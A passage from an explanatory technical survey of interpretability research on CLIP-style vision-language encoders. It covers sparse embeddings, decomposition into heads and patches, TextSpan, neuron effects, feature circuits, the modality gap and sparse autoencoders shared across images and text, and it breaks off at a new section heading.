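In classification, the sparse models were slightly worse on ImageNet and about equal on average. They were clearly worse at retrieval, especially the sparser one. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions usually mention several things. The sparse models were better at naming objects inside a given box (55.5% and 56.0% against 53.3%), which fits this explanation. If it is right, the vector for the cat photograph might represent the cat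 well but leave out some information about the sofa.

For comparison, Qin and colleagues tested an existing SAE on a smaller CLIP model. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%. The two results come from models of different sizes, so they don't directly show how much training for sparsity would outperform an SAE on the same encoder.

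Qin and colleagues measured interpretability with Clarity, the average similarity of the images that activate a feature, without weighting by activation strength. On ImageNet, with a CLIP encoder for comparison, the sparse models scored 0.549 and 0.559, two published SAEs scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the dataset's baseline was 0.485. The sparse models' advantage is modest, but the SAEs were not very sparse. One had about 900 active entries per image and the other more than 10,000, while the sparse models had 469 and 344. Pach and colleagues' SAEs, with about 20 active entries, would be a harder test.

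Sparse CLIP makes it easier to determine what a feature contributes to the model's output. The cosine between an image and a text is a sum of products, one for each coordinate, and none of the products can be negative. A coordinate that is active in both vectors therefore raises the cosine by exactly its product, with no reconstruction error. Qin and colleagues also report that many coordinates respond to both images and text, which the entries of SAEs trained on ordinary CLIP seldom do. But these advantages apply only to encoders trained this way. The CLIP and SigLIP encoders inside LLaVA and Gemma 3 produce dense vectors, so researchers still have to find their features after training.

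## How a CLIP image embedding breaks into contributions from heads and patches

An ordinary CLIP image vector can be split exactly into parts, each added by a different component of the encoder, although its coordinates are not sparse. A direct contribution is what one layer, head or patch adds to the final image vector without passing through any later layer. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) derives this split for CLIP's Vision Transformers and uses CLIP's text encoder to describe the parts. Unlike an SAE, the method needs no training and leaves no reconstruction error.

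### The image vector as a sum

The derivation follows from the residual stream. CLIP takes the class token's final state and applies a linear projection $P$ to get the image vector $v$. That state is the sum of the token's starting value $z^0_{\text{cls}}$ and everything the $L$ layers added to it, so

$$v = P z^0_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^l]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^l]_{\text{cls}}$$

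Each attention term is itself a sum over heads and positions. Head $h$ in layer $l$ gives position $i$ an attention weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ and multiplies the vector there by a matrix $W_{VO}^{l,h}$, the product of the head's $W_O$ and $W_V$. The direct contribution of that head from that position is

$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

A ViT-L/14 model has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 positions (256 patches and the class token), which makes 98,688 of these vectors for one photograph. Adding them up over positions gives one vector per head, while adding them up over layers and heads gives one vector per position. All of them lie in the same space as the caption vectors, so the dot product of a head's vector with the vector for "a cat" measures how far that head moved the image towards "a cat". CLIP also divides the score by the length of the whole image vector,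 which is the same for every caption and so doesn't affect which caption scores highest.

Layer normalisation complicates this slightly. Many versions of CLIP normalise the class token before the projection, using the mean and standard deviation of its entries, which depend on all the contributions together. Gandelsman and colleagues record these two numbers while the model processes the image and then treat them as constants. They include the scaling in $P$ and divide the remaining constant term equally among the contributions. The sum is then exact for that image, but it doesn't exactly predict the embedding without one of the heads, because removing a head would also change the standard deviation. The normalisation at the start of each layer isn't a problem, because it affects only what the layer receives, and the sum includes only what the layer adds.

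### Which layers write the vector

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced direct contributions with their averages over ImageNet's validation images and measured the drop in classification accuracy. Replacing all the MLP terms lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. Replacing the terms from all the attention layers except the last four made little difference, but replacing those four as well reduced accuracy drastically. In ViT-L/14, most of what distinguishes one image's vector from another's therefore comes directly from the 64 heads in the last four layers.

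The other layers can still affect the embedding indirectly. The ablation changed only the terms in the final sum, so the MLPs and early attention layers still passed their normal output to later layers. The late heads, for example, can copy information about a cat into the class token only if earlier layers have already put it in the patch vectors.

### TextSpan

TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues use to describe a head, looks for a short list of texts that accounts for most of the variation in the head's output:

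1. Run the model on many images and collect the head's contribution to each image vector.
2. Embed a large pool of candidate descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each text vector that lies in the space the head's outputs span.
3. Take the dot product of every description with every output. Select the description whose dot products vary most across the images.
4. Subtract the component along the selected description from all the outputs and all the other descriptions.
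5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list has the desired length.

Step 4 keeps near-synonyms off the list. Suppose a head's outputs on four images are (2, 1), (−2, 1), (2, −1) and (−2, −1), and the candidates are "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.8, 0.6) and "brightly lit" at (0, 1). The variances are 4, 2.92 and 1, so the algorithm selects "red". After the subtraction, only the second coordinate remains. "Crimson" shrinks to (0, 0.6) and its variance falls to 0.36. The algorithm therefore selects "brightly lit" next, since its variance is still 1.

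The main pool consisted of 3,498 sentences that ChatGPT wrote. These are some of the results for ViT-L/14, with layers numbered from 0:

| Head | Role | First descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | A semicircular arch; an isosceles triangle; an oval |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | Photos with the letters V, F and D |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | Six subjects; four people; the number 3 |
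| Layer 21, head 11 | Places | The Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro |
| Layer 20, head 5 | None apparent | Samoa; urban nostalgia; the letter K |

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the output of each of the 64 late heads with its projection onto 60 descriptions, and replaced everything else with its average. ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, against 75.3% for the full model, so the descriptions capture most of what these heads contribute to classification. ChatGPT's sentences did better than common English words or random vectors at every list length the researchers tried.

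The heads' roles in the table are less certain. Accuracy with 60 descriptions doesn't show that the first five sum up a head, and the researchers assigned the roles by reading the lists. After seeing early results, they also enlarged the pool by hand, asking ChatGPT for more descriptions of colours and letters, which made tidy lists for those properties more likely. Other work supports some of the roles. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Basile and colleagues that also found letter-reading heads in late layers. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) labelled heads in several CLIP models by showing ChatGPT five hand-labelled examples and asking it to name what each head's descriptions had in common.

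A head like number 5 in layer 20 may have no coherent role, or may have one only in combination with other heads. It may also respond to something that no sentence in the pool describes. A bigger pool could fix that last problem, but only for properties that CLIP's text encoder represents. If a head responds to a visual pattern that the text encoder doesn't represent, TextSpan will still return the closest descriptions in the pool, and the list may look meaningful.

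Other work loosens the method's requirements. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) learns a linear map from each component of another vision transformer into CLIP's space, so that text can describe an encoder trained without captions. The descriptions are still limited to what CLIP can represent. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) analyses the heads' weight matrices directly, so it needs no images. *Head Pursuit* (2025) uses a similar greedy search to describe head outputs in generative models.

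### Removing the heads that track the background

If a head tracks a property, removing the head should change how that property affects CLIP's output. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. CLIP often classifies a water bird on land as a land bird. They replaced the direct contributions of all the heads they had labelled as tracking places or locations with their averages, then measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

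| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads removed | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The labels were clearly useful in ViT-L/14, where the location heads gave a gain of 25.2 percentage points and the best random set gave 10. In the other two models, the gain from the location heads was only 5 or 6 points larger than the gain from the random ones, and ViT-H/14 still misclassified most of its worst group. Either the background also reaches the vector through heads with other labels, or the labels are less accurate for those models. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) replaces the manual reading of descriptions with an automatic comparison that identifies the heads to correct.

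### Contributions from patches

Grouping the same terms by position produces a heat map. For each patch, Gandelsman and colleagues take the dot product of its total contribution with a text vector, such as the one for "an image of a cat". Marking every patch above a threshold separates the cat from the background. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, this classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best other method and 65.7% for attention weights alone. The map can also show a single head's contributions. For one photograph, the strongest description for a head that tracks places was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the contributions came from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

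The pixel scores show that late patch vectors mostly still represent their own part of the image. But a patch's contribution is what late-layer heads copy from its position, and earlier layers have already mixed in information from elsewhere. A bright spot on the map may therefore reflect evidence from another part of the image, as with the outlier patches that Ro and colleagues studied.

### What neurons do through later heads

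MLP neurons hardly appear in this account because their direct contributions are small. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) examines what a neuron contributes through the attention heads in later layers. Suppose a neuron is active on a patch that shows the cat's whiskers. It adds a fixed vector $w$, scaled by its activation, to that patch's residual stream. A later head then attends from the class token to that patch and copies a transformed version of $w$ into the class token. The direct account includes this information but credits all of it to the head.

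The second-order effect separates out the neuron's share. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, with activation $p_i^{l,n}$ at position $i$, it is

$$\phi_n^l = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \big(p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big)$$

The first bracket depends on the image and is large when the neuron is active at a position that a later head attends to. The second bracket depends only on the model's weights and gives the direction in which that route moves the image vector.

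Ablating a neuron and rerunning the later layers can hide what it normally writes, because other neurons often make up for the loss. In layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model, replacing all the neurons' activations with their averages left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%. Removing only their second-order effects from the final sum, which gives later layers no chance to compensate, left it at 29.6%. The second-order effect therefore shows what a neuron normally writes better than ablation does, but it overstates how much the model depends on that neuron.

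The neurons' effects are concentrated in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct contributions. In a larger model, the drop in accuracy was smaller and spread over more layers. Each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Its effect points in roughly the same direction each time, so Gandelsman and colleagues could describe that direction as a weighted sum of text vectors. These descriptions often mix different concepts. One neuron's description included "yacht", "cabriolet" and a suit with pinstripes, which makes it a clear case of polysemanticity.

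They tested the descriptions by using them to generate images that CLIP would misclassify. To get dogs classified as deer, for example, they chose neurons that influence the choice between the two and collected other words from those neurons' descriptions. A language model put these words into captions about dogs, and an image generator drew the scenes. CLIP classified 22.7 out of 100 images as deer on average, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. In four other tasks the rate was only 5 to 8%, but it never exceeded 1.3% with random neurons. The descriptions evidently capture some associations that affect CLIP's output, though most of the images didn't cause the intended error.

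The formula treats the attention weights as fixed. A neuron can also change the attention weights of later heads, by altering the vectors used to compute them, and it can change the activations of other neurons. The value of $\phi$ includes neither effect.

### Encoders without a class token

The derivation assumes that every layer writes to the position that becomes the image vector. Encoders such as SigLIP have no such position, because they pool the final patch vectors with a small attention layer. The convolutional version of CLIP also ends with attention pooling, and *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) writes its output as a sum over the pooling heads and positions. Leaving out constant terms, the same split for a Vision Transformer is

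$$u = \sum_h \sum_i \alpha_i^h\,W_{VO}^h\,z_i^L$$

The split is exact as long as no nonlinear step follows. If the pooling stage also passes $u$ through an MLP, the image vector no longer divides exactly among heads or patches, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to all of $u$ at once. The term from this MLP could be large even though the MLP terms in CLIP are small, because this MLP comes at a different point in a different architecture.

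Strictly speaking, SigLIP's layers before the pooling stage contribute nothing directly to the image vector. Their output reaches it through the pooling attention, much as a CLIP neuron's output reaches it through later heads. The finding that the last four attention layers dominate in CLIP therefore needs a separate test in SigLIP. An account of the pooled vector also wouldn't explain what Gemma 3's language backbone receives.

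### Circuits across the encoder's layers

Direct contributions and second-order effects cover only the last steps before the output. To explain how an encoder recognises a cat from coloured patches, researchers need to follow features through all the layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP, DINOv2 and a Vision Transformer trained on labelled images.

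They trained a TopK SAE on the residual stream at each layer and treated its entries as the nodes of a graph. An extra node at each layer stands for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. An edge connects a feature $u$ in one layer to a feature $d$ in the next, with an importance of

$$I(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\nabla_u d \;(u-u')$$

Here $m$ is the score for a class such as "tabby", relative to the average class, and $u'$ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. The product estimates how much $m$ would change through $d$ if $u$ were set to its median. To find a circuit, the method selects the $k$ features in the last layer that matter most to $m$. It then selects the $k$ features in the previous layer with the strongest edges to those, and repeats this step back to the first layer.

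The number of patches is the main obstacle. An image with 196 patches and a class token has 197 positions, so a single pair of features has about 39,000 possible connections between positions. Kim and colleagues average each feature over all positions, which leaves one edge per pair of features. Because they need only the total over all connections, they sum the downstream feature over all positions, weighting each position by its effect on $m$, and compute the gradient of that sum. This takes a few seconds per image and is about 200 times faster than computing each connection separately.

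In the label-trained encoder's circuit for one image of a tabby cat, early features respond to fur texture and whiskers. Layer 8 features for whiskers and an eye feed into a layer 9 feature for a cat's face. Other layer 9 features, for stripes and animal fur, help activate a "tabby" feature in layer 10.

To test such circuits, the researchers measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's score that the circuit reproduces alone:

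$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

| Faithfulness | Trained on labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random SAE features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected SAE features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

SAE features made far better circuits than neurons did, especially in CLIP. But each score summarises circuits of many sizes, up to one with every feature in every layer. The circuits simple enough to draw have three features per layer, and the scores don't show how much of the model's behaviour such a small circuit reproduces. Kim and colleagues' correction for the model's noisy gradients was also essential. Without it, faithfulness in CLIP was 52.2%.

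Because the graph averages over positions, it doesn't show where in the image a feature was active or how the class token gathers information from the patches, which Kim and colleagues leave to later work. It also doesn't show which heads or MLPs turned one feature into the next. The head decomposition identifies the components but covers only their direct contributions, so the two methods complement each other.

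For a practical test, the researchers chose seven ImageNet classes that earlier work had linked to misleading cues, such as graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. They drew the circuit for one image per class, picked out the misleading feature by hand and removed it from the model. They then measured how well the class score separated real examples from images that contained only the cue, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Removing the features raised the average from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy went from 84.9% to 84.8%. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917. One image per class was therefore enough to find a feature that mattered across many images. However, the test used only the encoder trained on labels, and the same repair may work less well on CLIP because its circuits are less faithful.

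## When images and text share a concept in the embedding space

CLIP gives a photograph of a cat a high score with the caption "a cat", which suggests that the two vectors share a "cat" feature. That could mean three things: the same feature activates for the photograph and the caption, the cat components of the two vectors point in the same direction, or the feature helps CLIP to pick the right caption. An SAE makes it possible to separate these claims. Suppose it rebuilds the image vector $x$ from directions $d_i$ with activations $z_i$, and the caption vector $y$ from the same dictionary with activations $z'_j$. Leaving out constant terms, their dot product is

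$$x \cdot y = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} z_i\, z'_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The activation claim is that the same entry is active in both codes. The direction claim is about $d_i \cdot d_j$, where entry $i$ represents cats in images and entry $j$ represents cats in text. The matching claim is that the whole sum is larger for the right caption than for the wrong ones.

A feature can activate for both images and text without helping to match them. For example, a toy encoder could represent a cat photograph as (1, 0, 0, 0), a dog photograph as (0, 1, 0, 0), the caption "a cat" as (0, 0, 1, 0) and the caption "a dog" as (0, 0, 0, 1). An SAE feature that adds the first and third coordinates activates for cats in both photographs and captions, and never for dogs. But the cat photograph has a cosine similarity of 0 with both captions, so the similarity scores don't identify the right one.

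An image and a caption can also match without sharing an entry. If one entry activates only for cat photographs, another only for cat captions, and their directions have a cosine of 0.6, the pair adds 0.6 to the dot product when both activations are 1. A shared direction may not help with matching. If all images and captions had the same component along it, that component would raise every score equally.

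### The modality gap

Image and text vectors occupy separate regions of CLIP's embedding space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first described this separation in *Mind the Gap* and named it the modality gap. They measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector, which was 0.82 for 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO. For comparison, two unit vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart.

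Liang and colleagues traced part of the gap between image and text embeddings to the encoders' state before training. A deep network tends to map all its inputs into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated inputs get similar vectors. In a convolutional network with random weights, the average cosine similarity between two images was 0.99, and the effect persisted when the inputs were noise. The cone's position depends on the random weights: when they initialised the same model 25 times and gave it the same data, they got 25 different cones. CLIP's two encoders therefore start with their embeddings in different cones, and would do so even if both processed images.

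The contrastive loss does little to bring the image and text cones together during training. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other, rescaled them to length one and recomputed the loss, which multiplies the cosines by a factor $t$. The loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 when $t$ was 100, CLIP's final value. When $t$ was smaller, closing the gap lowered the loss. They also trained two models from scratch on COCO. In one, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they first rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors, which reduced the starting gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75. Both the starting weights and the loss therefore contribute to the gap.

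Researchers still disagree about which aspect of training causes the modality gap. In a simulation, Liang and colleagues found that a gap lowered the loss only when some images were closer to the wrong caption than to their own. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained even in an idealised setting without the causes proposed in earlier work, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other candidates, including insufficient training and biased information in the training pairs, and notes that most of the evidence comes from small numbers of pairs.

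A gap between image and text vectors doesn't prevent matching them. If all image vectors share one offset and all text vectors another, and both offsets are perpendicular to the directions that encode content, they change every image-text dot product by the same amount. Such a constant doesn't change CLIP's loss, and SigLIP's learned bias $b$ can absorb it. Closing the gap doesn't reliably improve the model. Liang and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 90.1% to 90.8% by widening the gap, and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, from 54.1% to 56.5% by narrowing it.

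### Most SAE entries respond to one modality

Qin and colleagues point out that most SAEs for CLIP are trained only on image activations, so they can't show which features images and text share. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on both image and text embeddings. They used 600,000 COCO embeddings from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. AIMv2 is autoregressive, meaning it learns by predicting its input piece by piece.

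They compared five dictionary-learning methods by plotting how much of the variance in the embeddings each captured against the number of active entries. The methods included TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, a JumpReLU SAE, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older technique. The SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better at the same sparsity, and BatchTopK did slightly better than the others.

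A dictionary is more credible if retraining produces the same entries. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 entries on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random seed. They paired the entries of each two dictionaries in the way that gave the highest average cosine:

$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $c$ is the number of entries and $\pi$ is the pairing. The result was only 0.16. Random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, a common width for these models, would score about 0.1. But the 512 entries that accounted for about 99% of all activation had a stability of 0.92. The common entries represented things like "red" or "two women", while the unstable ones included rare but recognisable concepts such as yaks. When the researchers varied the training mixture from five images per text to five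 texts per image, they found that the most active entries stayed largely the same, although they judged this from maps of the dictionaries and gave no stability figure.

They then computed a modality score for each entry, which is its average activation on images divided by the sum of its averages on images and on text. A score of 1 means the entry activates only for images, 0 means only for text, and 0.5 means equally for both. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. When the entries were weighted by activation, almost all of them were specific to either images or text. The entries that retraining recovers most reliably are therefore mostly not shared in the sense of activating for both images and text.

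Papadimitriou and colleagues projected all the embeddings onto each entry's direction and tested how well the result separated images from text. For many entries, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, the accuracy was close to chance, so the direction itself has little to do with modality. Such an entry can still activate for only one modality, and in a summary on their institute's website, they attribute this mismatch to the SAE's selection step. Suppose a banana photograph scores 0.48 on an entry and a banana caption scores 0.52. If the cut-off is 0.50, the entry activates only for the caption, although the two scores are nearly equal.

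To find out how single-modality entries support matching, the researchers computed a bridge score for each pair of entries:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i\, z'_j\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The score averages terms of the dot product at the start of this section over images and their own captions, so a high score means that the two entries are often active together and point in similar directions. In CLIP, a text entry for "banana" had high scores with image entries for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut into pieces. This shows that separate image and text entries can contribute to the cosine of a matching pair. But because the score doesn't include wrong captions, two entries that were active for almost every image and every caption could score highly without helping CLIP choose between captions.

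### The Iso-Energy Assumption

The SAE's selection step might be splitting concepts that the encoder represents in a common form. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, which appeared at the ICLR conference, try to recover the shared concepts by changing how the SAE learns. Their argument has four steps:

1. An image and its caption both express a small set of underlying concepts, such as "rabbit" and "forest", each in its own medium.
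2. The encoder and the SAE together should approximately reverse this process and recover the concepts.
3. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the embeddings equally well, so good reconstruction doesn't identify the right one.
4. A shared concept leaves evidence in both media. This redundancy can guide the choice, because the entry for such a concept should have the same energy, meaning the same average squared activation, on images as on text.

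The last step is the Iso-Energy Assumption. For entry $k$ it requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\big[z_k^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\big[z_k^2\big]$$

An entry can have equal energy in images and text without representing a shared concept. For example, it might respond to photographs of cats and captions about trucks. A shared concept can also have unequal energy, because captions leave things out. If people photograph many sofas but seldom mention them, "sofa" will have more energy in images. The researchers therefore count an entry as shared if images account for between 5% and 95% of its energy, so one modality can have up to 19 times as much as the other. They report that the exact cut-off matters little because most entries fall near 0%, 50% or 100%.

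The aligned SAE uses a stricter condition during training. It adds a term to the loss that rewards similar codes for an image and its own caption:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{n=1}^{b}\cos\big(z^{(n)}_{\text{img}},\, z^{(n)}_{\text{txt}}\big)$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $\beta$ sets the strength of the reward. The underlying SAE is a matching pursuit model, which selects the entry that best fits the vector, subtracts that entry's contribution and repeats this on the remainder. Dhimoïla and colleagues show in their appendix that the reward had almost no effect on CLIP when $\beta$ was below $10^{-4}$. Above $10^{-3}$, the SAE learned useless entries that were active for every input, since these make any two codes more alike. The researchers chose the largest $\beta$ for which the share of variance captured fell by less than five percentage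 points.

### Tests with known and unknown answers

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a real encoder, so Dhimoïla and colleagues first generated artificial embeddings from dictionaries of their own, with cosines distributed like CLIP's. In one dataset, each shared concept had almost the same direction in images and text, while in the other the two directions clearly differed, so the assumption was false. They measured how far the learned directions were from the true ones and scored how closely the activations matched, with 1 being a perfect match.

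| | Distance from true directions | Match of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption false, ordinary SAE | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Assumption false, aligned SAE | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Assumption true, ordinary SAE | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Assumption true, aligned SAE | 0.184 | 0.52 |

All four SAEs captured at least 99% of the variance. When the concepts were shared, the ordinary SAE still split them into image and text entries, so the single-modality entries that Papadimitriou and colleagues found could partly be a product of the method. The aligned SAE did better, although its activations matched the true ones only moderately. When the concepts had separate directions, the aligned SAE did not merge them despite the reward.

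For the main test, the researchers trained both kinds of SAE on a million image-text pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned web images. They used six encoders, including two from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Each cell in the table gives the result for the ordinary SAE first, then the aligned one. The alignment ratio is the total bridge score of pairs with at least one shared entry, divided by the total for pairs with none. Recall is the share of images and captions that the model matches correctly within a batch of 256 pairs.

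| | Variance captured | Alignment ratio | Recall lost without single-modality entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 0.859 / 0.837 | 0.33 / 4.23 | 0.224 / 0.125 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 0.793 / 0.787 | 1.57 / 4.09 | 0.039 / 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 0.754 / 0.742 | 4.07 / 16.02 | 0.037 / 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 0.755 / 0.747 | 8.74 / 16.58 | 0.001 / 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 / 0.784 | 1.37 / 2.18 | 0.023 / 0.006 |
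| SigLIP 2 | 0.884 / 0.885 | 0.71 / 1.48 | 0.007 / −0.006 |

The aligned SAE reconstructed the embeddings about as well and relied more on shared entries in every model. The ratio rose more than tenfold in the smaller CLIP model and by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9 in the others, although Dhimoïla and colleagues write that it rose more than tenfold across models. In SigLIP 2 the ratio was 1.48, so about 40% of the bridge score came from pairs of single-modality entries. This doesn't support their conclusion that shared entries carry the entire alignment between images and text.

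The choice of SAE matters as well as the reward. In their appendix, Dhimoïla and colleagues compared the aligned SAE with a plain TopK SAE on the smaller CLIP model. The aligned SAE had a higher alignment ratio (4.23 against 1.98) and captured more variance, but the TopK SAE lost less recall when they removed its single-modality entries (0.05 against 0.12). Some of the aligned SAE's advantage in the table may therefore come from comparing it with an ordinary matching pursuit SAE, which did badly on this model.

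### Removing the single-modality entries

The few single-modality entries with very high energy were near-copies of each other. Their directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and no two were active for the same input. They behave like slight variations on one fixed offset for images and another for text, which is how a modality gap would appear in an SAE. Weaker single-modality entries represented things like badly cropped pictures or lists of names in captions.

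When the researchers rebuilt the LAION embeddings from the shared entries alone, the distance between the average image and text embeddings in the smaller CLIP model fell from 0.72 to 0.04, but its recall also fell, from 0.882 to 0.760. The other five encoders lost at most 0.019 in recall. On COCO, which the SAEs had not seen in training, all six lost between 0.030 and 0.104. The claim that removing the unshared entries closes the gap without harming performance therefore holds for most of the encoders on LAION, but less well on new data.

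A simpler way to try to close the gap is to subtract the average image vector from every image vector and the average text vector from every text vector. On LAION, this raised recall by 0.01 on average, but it only aligned the centres of the two sets. In the smaller CLIP model, the earth mover's distance between the image and text vectors stayed at 0.69, while removing the single-modality entries cut it from 0.68 to 0.36. The gap is therefore more than a constant offset, although the offset is the part that can be removed without making matching worse.

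The shared entries also helped with editing a query. Adding the text vector for "is not red but blue" to the image vector of a ruby should give something close to a sapphire, but the text vector also brings in text-only components. Dhimoïla and colleagues kept only the text vector's shared entries and tested the method on FashionIQ, a set of clothing photographs with descriptions of how one differs from another. With SigLIP 2, a classifier could distinguish ordinary queries from real image vectors 99% of the time, but filtered queries only 61% of the time (chance is 50%). The filtered queries found the right image slightly more often than the ordinary ones in all six encoders.

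### Does the aligned SAE discover shared concepts or impose them?

The alignment ratio is weak evidence that the aligned SAE discovered shared concepts, because training directly rewards an image and its caption for activating the same entries. The artificial data are a better control, since the reward didn't merge concepts with clearly different directions. Dhimoïla and colleagues also cite a test of how well each direction separates images from text. The reward doesn't act on the single-modality entries in this test, yet many of them identified the wrong modality in the ordinary SAE and almost none did in the aligned SAE.

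Neither control rules out a milder form of imposition. In the toy encoder, an SAE could reconstruct both cat vectors exactly by using a shared direction, (½, 0, ½, 0), and adding (½, 0, −½, 0) for photographs and (−½, 0, ½, 0) for captions. Removing the two single-modality entries would make the cat photograph and its caption identical, although the encoder gave them a cosine of 0. The real encoders are less extreme, since they could match images and captions before anyone trained an SAE. But if their image and text directions for "cat" were merely similar, an SAE could still replace them with one shared entry and two small corrections, and recall might hardly change.

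Papadimitriou and colleagues' bridges and Dhimoïla and colleagues' shared entries may therefore be two descriptions of the same vectors. Good reconstruction isn't evidence for one description over the other, and the artificial data covered only directions that were almost identical or clearly different. A test with directions at an intermediate cosine, such as 0.8, would show whether the aligned SAE separates similar concepts or merges them.

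The tests on real encoders also use the SAE's reconstructions, which lose some of the matching ability even before any dictionary entries are removed. In the smaller CLIP model, recall on LAION was 0.97 with the original embeddings and 0.88 with the full reconstruction, so the dictionary is missing some of what links images to text. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested only encoders with separate image and text branches, and leave open whether generative models have the same structure.

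## Whether visual tokens can be read as language inside the model

CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with text. A language model trained only on text does not, but a single linear layer can connect it to an image encoder. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues showed this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022). They froze both the encoder and the language model, and trained only the linear layer to produce captions. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) describes a similar design.

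The linear layer for CLIP has about 12.6 million weights, so it could learn what captions are usually like without learning anything about a particular image. Merullo and colleagues therefore also trained a layer for an encoder with random weights, and tested the language model on questions with no image. In the table, the caption score is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions that people wrote for the same image. The animal column gives the share of captions that named the right animal, and the last column gives accuracy on questions about images after four worked examples.

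| Encoder | Trained on | Caption score | Right animal | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images and captions | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Images with class labels | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | Images only | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | Nothing | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |
| No image | | | | 37.0% |

All the trained encoders produced much better captions than the random one, including BEIT, which had never been trained on words or labels. BEIT's captions were vaguer than CLIP's, but when they named the wrong animal, it was about as closely related to the right one as the wrong animals in CLIP's captions were. Fine-tuning BEIT on class labels raised its caption score to 51.0. The results for question answering were weaker, with CLIP improving on no image by about 3 percentage points, or by 13 points when the prompt contained no worked examples.

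A linear map can therefore convert image content into a form that a language model can use. But the backbone's layers could process the resulting visual tokens correctly even if the tokens lay far from every word vector, so researchers have to examine the tokens themselves to learn whether they resemble words.

### Three lenses on one patch

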